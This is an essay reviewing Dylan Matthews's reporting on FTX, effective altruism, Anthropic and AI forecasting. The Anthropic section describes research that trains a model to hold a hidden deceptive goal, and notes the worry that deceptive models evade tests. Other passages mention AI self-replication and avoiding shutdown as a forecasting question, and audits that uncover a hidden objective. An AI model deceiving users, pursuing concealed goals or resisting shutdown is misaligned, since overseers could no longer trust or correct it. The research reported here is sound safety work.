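FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had promised customers that their money would be secure, but he moved it to Alameda, which he controlled, and used it for purposes the customers had not authorised (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). The Future Fund's staff resigned that month over possible "deception or dishonesty" and feared that the fund would not honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

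Matthews gave his explanation in December, in the Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*. He wrote that he had been too angry and depressed to say much for weeks, and that he was most disturbed by how much of himself he saw in Bankman-Fried. Both grew up in college towns and were drawn early to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

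He began by arguing that three things were not to blame. The first was earning to give. He argued that an ordinary trader who donates his pay takes a job someone else would have done anyway, while Bankman-Fried created companies and risks that would not otherwise have existed. This distinction is real, but the reasoning behind earning to give isn't limited to salaried jobs. If more money does more good, founding an exchange is better than working for one. Matthews had followed the same logic in his 2013 example of John Paulson.

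He also defended longtermism, which was facing a backlash that included The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. He argued that in practice longtermist funders paid for work on pandemics, AI and nuclear war, and that people don't have to care about the year 3000 to fear something that could kill billions now. This is a good defence of how Bankman-Fried's foundations spent their money, but it doesn't address whether a belief in astronomical stakes made Bankman-Fried more willing to take risks, or to take other people's savings, to get that money.

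Matthews was openly pessimistic on the subject of billionaires. He argued that American politics resists change and that a campaign for a law no corporation wants has few sources of money. Union membership fell from 20.1 percent of workers in 1983 to 10.3 percent in 2021, and even the union-aligned Economic Policy Institute got only 14 percent of its funding from unions. Rich donors had paid for abolitionism and for the legal campaign that ended school segregation. He acknowledged the scholar Megan Ming Francis's argument that the fund behind that campaign had pushed the NAACP away from fighting lynching. He concluded that relying on such donors was anti-democratic but still "the best of a few rotten options".

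He instead blamed the movement's culture, starting with the influence of academic philosophers. Their profession rewards surprising conclusions and memorable thought experiments, and he thought effective altruists had begun to mistake these for practical advice. He also blamed utilitarianism without limits, which could seem to justify killing a healthy person to save several patients with his organs. Nobody would go to a hospital that did this. Matthews argued that when a theory leads to such an ugly conclusion, one should abandon it or limit it, for instance by adding a rule against killing.

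Matthews's best evidence of Bankman-Fried's recklessness was an interview Bankman-Fried gave to the economist Tyler Cowen. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing a game that had a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so by that measure playing always looks slightly better than stopping. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. As in Pascal's mugging, the expected value is high only because the prize is large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

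Matthews thought Alameda might have made a similar bet. According to an account of a staff meeting, unconfirmed when Matthews wrote, Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, said that in the summer of 2022 she and Bankman-Fried had to choose between letting Alameda default and taking FTX customers' money to prop it up. The researcher David Dalrymple noted that taking the money was double or nothing, because it could save both companies or sink both, whereas a default would have left FTX standing.

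As a remedy, Matthews proposed that the movement become much more risk-averse and copy older foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller, which have accountants, personnel departments and clear procedures for deciding on grants. He thought donors should keep their distance. Members of Bankman-Fried's charity and political networks had sometimes copied Bankman-Fried on emails pitching ideas to Matthews, which is not how most foundations work. Matthews held up Open Philanthropy as the model. He also wanted funders to say plainly that they were fighting specific existential risks, and to leave speculation about colonising the galaxy to philosophers.

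### Chappell's reply and the Forum discussion

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied on the EA Forum in *Reflections on Vox’s “How effective altruism let SBF happen”*. He agreed that the movement was immature and too dismissive of established ways of running institutions, but denied that philosophy was the problem. He argued that no philosophy recommends giving one young man unchecked control of a company, and that putting equally young anticapitalist activists in charge would be no safer. He thought the movement needed older people with institutional experience and a division of labour between those who develop ideas and those who carry them out.

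In a further comment, Chappell noted that Matthews had accused philosophers of eroding the boundary between thought experiments and real decisions, while finding most of the actual funding decisions sensible. If so, Matthews's complaint was about how the movement presented itself. This is a serious problem for the article, because he could only have answered it by showing that abstract philosophy had led to bad grants, and he had argued the opposite to defend longtermism.

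Chappell also said that no philosophical view made Bankman-Fried's decisions wise, since he had plainly not maximised happiness. This argument defends the theory, but people who believe that only consequences matter may still be quicker to talk themselves into breaking a rule, even if the theory, properly applied, requires them to keep it.

Several commenters doubted that Matthews had shown any such influence in this case. One argued that a competent utilitarian would have expected to be caught, and that other effective altruists had found Bankman-Fried's attitude to the doubling game bizarre. If so, the game is evidence about him more than about the movement. Another thought that FTX should be compared with other crypto start-ups, since effective altruist organisations had no say in how it was run. The same commenter was unconvinced by the recommendation about foundations, because grantees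 suffered when the money vanished and from the fact that some of it was stolen, and both would have happened however little Bankman-Fried had been involved in the grantmaking. The Future Fund's delegated budgets arguably made it less centralised than Open Philanthropy.

Another reader asked what the movement could have done, other than refuse Bankman-Fried's money, if he insisted on running things his own way. The reader thought Open Philanthropy was professional because Moskovitz and Tuna had chosen to step back, and that the movement had no power to demand the same of anyone else.

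One commenter did support Matthews's point about academic incentives, listing subjects, including infinite ethics and the argument that we live in a simulation, on which the movement had funded research but never acted on the results. Chappell replied that everyone overstates the importance of their own work. That is true, but funders still have to correct for this bias.

Given the replies, Matthews's case for better governance is good, but his case for blaming philosophy is weak. His boldest claim was that the fraud happened "precisely because" Bankman-Fried believed in utilitarianism and effective altruism, and the article's evidence was a podcast answer and an unconfirmed account of a meeting.

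### The grant to Future Perfect

In August 2022 Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation, awarded Vox's Future Perfect section $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Matthews's August article disclosed a "project grant" from the foundation in parentheses, without giving the amount. His December article gave the amount near the top and said that the project was on hold and that Future Perfect kept editorial control.

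Matthews wished in hindsight that the section had not taken the money, which had not helped its reporting and had put its reputation at risk. But he did not regret the decision given what anyone knew at the time, and he cited the 26 percent fall in American newsroom employment between 2008 and 2020. Chris Roush, then dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, took a stricter view in Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO of failed cryptocurrency* (2022), saying that news organisations should have looked harder at a donor from such a volatile and opaque industry and should return the money promptly. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* called the December article "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors".

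Defector's description leaves out how much of the article is criticism. The August disclosure is more awkward, because readers of a long article about Bankman-Fried's influence learned that he had paid for some of the section's work, but not that the sum was $200,000.

According to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got From Disgraced FTX*, the project was about bottlenecks in technology and innovation. Matthews now makes grants on a similar subject at Coefficient Giving. Vox Media had apparently spent $14,000 before the scandal broke and said it would give the rest to a restitution fund if one was created. Matthews had worried that returned money might never reach the victims, but other recipients found a way to repay theirs. ProPublica (2022), a nonprofit newsroom that had received $1.6 million from the same foundation, later agreed to repay it through the FTX bankruptcy case.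 The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, set its grant aside and had returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less expenses, by 2024, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*.

### Bankman-Fried and the reforms since 2022

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

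Bankman-Fried argues that his investments, which included a stake in Anthropic, were sound and would have covered customers' losses. The appeals court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. The law of fraud thus already contains the kind of limit that Matthews wanted utilitarians to accept, because obtaining someone's money by deceit is a crime even if the money goes into a good bet. The ruling does not settle whether a moral theory led Bankman-Fried to make the bet.

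Effective altruism has moved toward the reforms Matthews asked for, partly by default. Bankman-Fried's foundations disappeared, which left Open Philanthropy, Matthews's example of a well-run institution, as by far the largest funder. Now called Coefficient Giving, it describes its growing spending as work on AI and biosecurity, the plain language about specific risks that Matthews had recommended. But the movement still depends on a few donors, as it did when this worried him in August 2022. Anthropic's co-founders may soon join them, and the movement has no more power over how they organise their giving than it had over Bankman-Fried.

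## AI reporting from 2023 and the 2026 admission of error

By the end of 2022 Matthews accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, but he doubted that anyone knew which safety work would help and which would do damage. In May 2023 he visited Anthropic, whose whole strategy depended on the answer. Its seven co-founders, all formerly of OpenAI, were building some of the world's most capable AI models because they thought this was the way to learn how to make them safe.

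### The profile of Anthropic

Vox published Matthews's profile of Anthropic in July 2023. It begins with an experiment in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher, wanted to create a version of Claude, the company's language model, that would lie to its users. The model would have a public goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, to see if the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned that ordinary training might simply remove the deception. Hubinger agreed, but said the team would then not know whether it had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

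Kaplan thought that only experiments could settle such questions. His 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that "theorists have no clue what's going on". The experiments had to use frontier models, the most capable of their time, which almost nobody outside a few rich companies could build. His colleague Jack Clark, who led the policy team, said that politicians respond to dangers they can see in an existing system, not to hypothetical ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, hoped that a visibly safer company would shame its competitors into doing more. He said that OpenAI and DeepMind were already investing more in mechanistic interpretability.

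Anthropic's leaders also thought they could not start a race while they were behind. An engineer told Matthews that the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022 but had held it back because it considered it unsafe. Matthews objected that a trailing company can still make the leader hurry. Pepsi sells less than Coca-Cola, but without Pepsi, Coca-Cola would probably charge more and innovate less. This is a good objection, and it also counts against Amodei's hopes, because if competitors pay enough attention to Anthropic to copy its safety research, they will also react to its products.

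A leaked presentation showed that Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion for models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". Matthews's other objection was that a company that needed its next deal to survive might release a model before it was sure the model was safe. Clark more or less agreed, calling the incentives of corporations "horrendously warped, including ours".

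David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, went further and doubted that the experiments would work, because a deceptive model might pass any test its makers devised. Anthropic's argument depends on the experiments working, since building frontier models can only be worth speeding up AI development if studying them reveals the dangers.

The company's answer to the problem of money was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five people with no shares in the company and only modest pay. The trust would hold a special class of stock that paid no dividends and that nobody could sell. In time it would elect three of the company's five directors. Trustees would choose their own successors, and executives could not veto their choices. Matthews noticed the trustees' ties to effective altruism, and also that the trust did not commit the company to doing anything in particular. Anthropic made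 no promise like the one in OpenAI's charter, of which Amodei had been the main author, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first and to help it instead.

FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, so the people whose money Bankman-Fried had taken had a strong reason to want the company to succeed. Matthews again disclosed the Bankman-Fried grant, and added that the foundation of James McClave, a hedge fund manager, helped pay for Future Perfect. McClave had also invested in Anthropic. The profile mentions both of McClave's connections in the same paragraph but doesn't state that one of Future Perfect's funders therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

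The profile ends with Clark's remark that it was strange for this not to be a government project. Matthews could see why it wasn't. Anthropic was advertising for software engineers at $300,000 to $450,000 plus stock, while a national laboratory offered machine learning scientists with doctorates $120,000 to $144,000. He wrote that he would have gone private too in the founders' place. But he asked whether work this important should depend on public money or private interests.

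Anthropic no longer trails its competitors, and since it went public in November 2026 it has also had public shareholders to satisfy. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is roughly what Matthews feared in 2023, although it does not show that investors were the reason.

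### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

In March 2024 Matthews told readers that after writing a lot about whether AI could kill everyone, "I still don't really know where I come down." He had been reading a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which measures how well people predict events. The institute had earlier found that experts on AI and other existential risks were far more worried about AI than superforecasters, who have a measured record of predicting world events accurately, and it ran the new study to find out why.

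The researchers recruited 22 people from the two camps for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study a disagreement together. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse so deep that fewer than a million people, or less than $1 trillion of yearly output, remained for at least a million years. They read new material and debated it with the other side in moderated discussions. The median expert spent 31 hours on this and the median superforecaster 80.

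The debate barely changed the two groups' estimates. The worried group went from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics went from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Either answer should bring the camps closer, by alarming the sceptics or reassuring the worried. But when the researchers paired people from opposite camps, the average gap between them was 22.7 percentage points, and this question was expected to close only 1.2 points, or about 5 percent of the gap.

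The camps disagreed more about the long run. The sceptics thought human-level AI would take longer, partly because robots would have to learn physical tasks such as flipping a pancake. They also thought the burden of proof lay with anyone claiming that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the pessimists found it extraordinary to expect that species to survive alongside something smarter. Matthews thought most laypeople would side with the sceptics, but he understood the pessimists, since *Homo sapiens* had outlived every other intelligent ape. The comparison is loose, because people are designing AI and can try to choose its goals, though the two camps disagreed about whether they can do that reliably.

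Matthews left out a finding that makes the sceptics look much less relaxed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also gives their forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40 percent in the worried group. This forecast covers a broader outcome and a much longer period, so it does not contradict the 0.12 percent figure. But it suggests that many of the sceptics thought AI was dangerous and doubted only that the worst would happen this century.

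Even 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, far higher than the probabilities like 10⁻¹⁷ that Matthews had associated with AI risk in 2015. A 1 in 830 chance of catastrophe is worth taking seriously even without counting 10⁵² future people.

### Predicting AI, and AI that predicts

In September 2025, Matthews tried to check whether superforecasters or experts had been right so far in their disagreement about AI. He did so in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). The full headline included the claim that they were all wrong. He began with two well-informed people whose views had moved in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence for AI, had come to expect it sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect it later, because models still could not learn on the job as people do. Matthews knew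 less than either of them and wanted another way to decide.

The tournament dated from 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
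| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

"All wrong" is a little harsh on the experts. An event with a 43.5 percent chance happens often, and the four results are not independent, since one unexpected burst of progress could produce all of them. But both groups clearly expected too little progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, did worse.

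The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. This counts against using general forecasting skill to decide whether the worried people's views on extinction deserve more trust. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, however, so the experts may still have had a real advantage on their own subject.

Matthews also reported in 2025 that people still forecast better than AI systems, though he described the gap as narrowing. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has measured the gap by having a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the top bots answer the same questions. The human lead narrowed in late 2024, from 11.3 points per question to 8.9, but then grew to 17.7 and 20.0 in the first half of 2025. According to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), it had fallen to 1.25 by spring 2026 and was 0.26 over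 the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 94 percent of the time.

The results of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, are more dramatic. People took the top two places in the spring and an AI came third, as Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, noted in July. An AI won the next one, the first ever to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and Wilson found that four of the ten human professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. But Matthews's 2025 article is out of date. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written that same year that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, withdrew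 the claim in August. (He was by then working with a company that makes forecasting AI, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says himself.)

These systems may eventually help with the question that left Matthews undecided, but they have not yet. They have been shown to work on events that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still have to learn how well they work on other kinds of question, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another. Most useful questions about AI policy are conditional, and a forecast about 2100 takes decades to check.

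### "The AI people have been right a lot"

On 15 April 2026 Matthews posted *The AI people have been right a lot* to the EA Forum. In it he recalls the 2015 conference, which was on the record for journalists. Later ones weren't, and he says he was the reason. At the 2015 conference he met Chris Olah, then at Google, Amanda Askell, a philosophy student, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal. Olah later helped found Anthropic and the field of mechanistic interpretability. Askell is responsible for Claude's personality, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety. Matthews had thought a career in AI was a bad bet, and he wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

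Matthews says only that he should have been open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He does not say that he should have adopted these people's views on how dangerous AI was or how it ranked against other causes, since they disagreed about both, and Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved into safety work full-time.

Matthews blames two habits for his error. First, he judged the worry about AI by who shared it. He reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He now thinks these groups are worse at prediction than he assumed, or less interested in it. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go, and businesses were unprepared for COVID. Second, he was prejudiced against anything that sounded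 like futurism. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" who could take self-driving cars seriously, because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outwit people.

The second habit is harder to condemn than he suggests. In 2015 there was little empirical evidence to use, and he still thinks that reasoning of this kind often fails. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists with a poor record. Experts in the 2022 tournament expected that by 2024 machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who had decided to take bold predictions about technology more seriously would have done well on AI but badly on carbon capture.

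Matthews's remedy is to trust the particular community that predicted transformative AI, and he names three forecasters. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of effective altruism and the circles around it, made predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Matthews calls their predictions very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews put the likely total at $650–700 billion.

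This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Matthews picked the forecasters after seeing how their predictions turned out, and a year is not very far ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which the median respondent was also close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI reached 40.7 percent. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The respondents may well have come from the same circles as Cotra and Wildeford, but the result suggests that by late 2024 people who followed the field closely could predict the next year of AI fairly well. Anticipating AI's progress in 2015 was much more impressive, and Matthews has better grounds for trusting the people who did that.

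He still doesn't believe everything they say. He is extremely sceptical of predictions that AI will make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, although in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He also doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert soon. His model is a remark by the writer Keith Gessen about a historian who treated the Bolshevik Revolution as a minor episode in Russian history. People told the historian he was crazy, but nobody would have called him a fool.

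The retraction suits Matthews's employer, Coefficient Giving, which is a major funder of AI safety. But he had already said he was wrong about superintelligence in August 2022, more than three years before he took the job, and his own grants are in other areas.

### Did being right help?

In 2022, Matthews asked whether safety work made things better or worse. His 2026 essay does little to resolve that doubt. He calls the work of Olah, Askell and Shlegeris "incredibly impactful", but that phrase could describe a good or a bad effect.

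One reader on the Forum objected that he saw no clear evidence that the safety community had reduced the risk, though he said he knew little about its work and was reluctant to admit that he had been wrong to doubt it. He argued that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway because customers want reliable products. He thought effective altruism might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and caged hens. Another reader, who had expected AI to come to nothing, replied that the community had been right about AI's progress and that whether it had changed the risk was a separate debate.

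Others replied with an experiment in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only question the model failed. This is good evidence that auditors need access, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because one of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the answer by searching the data. The sceptic also thought the set-up was artificial.

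Another commenter listed what the movement had helped to build, including government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR and programmes that train researchers. Somebody else pointed out that these are means to safety, and the sceptic had doubted whether they worked. The reply was that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody can have prevented one. That is reasonable, but it does not settle whether these means work.

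Malaria nets, which the sceptic prefers, are also worth less if AI might kill everyone within a few years. Estimates of what a net achieves assume that the child it saves will live a full life and earn more for decades.

The newsletter essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* is a harsher reply by henryaj, who became an effective altruist in about 2013. He argues that people who feared AI early helped to build it. Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it became the step that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Effective altruists were also among the first to work out scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves with more computing power. He thinks that without scaling laws nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on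 a single training run. He compares these effective altruists unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a chain reaction could make a bomb and at first kept quiet about it.

henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. His best evidence that it might not have is the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI, in which Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model while many colleagues doubted the idea or wanted to go more slowly. So a man who worried about AI does seem to have brought large models forward. It is less likely that they would never have come without him. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and it had plenty of computing power. The likelier cost is a few lost years. How much those years would have been worth depends partly on what Kaplan told Matthews in 2023,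 because if safety research needs frontier models to experiment on, much of it could not have started until somebody built them.
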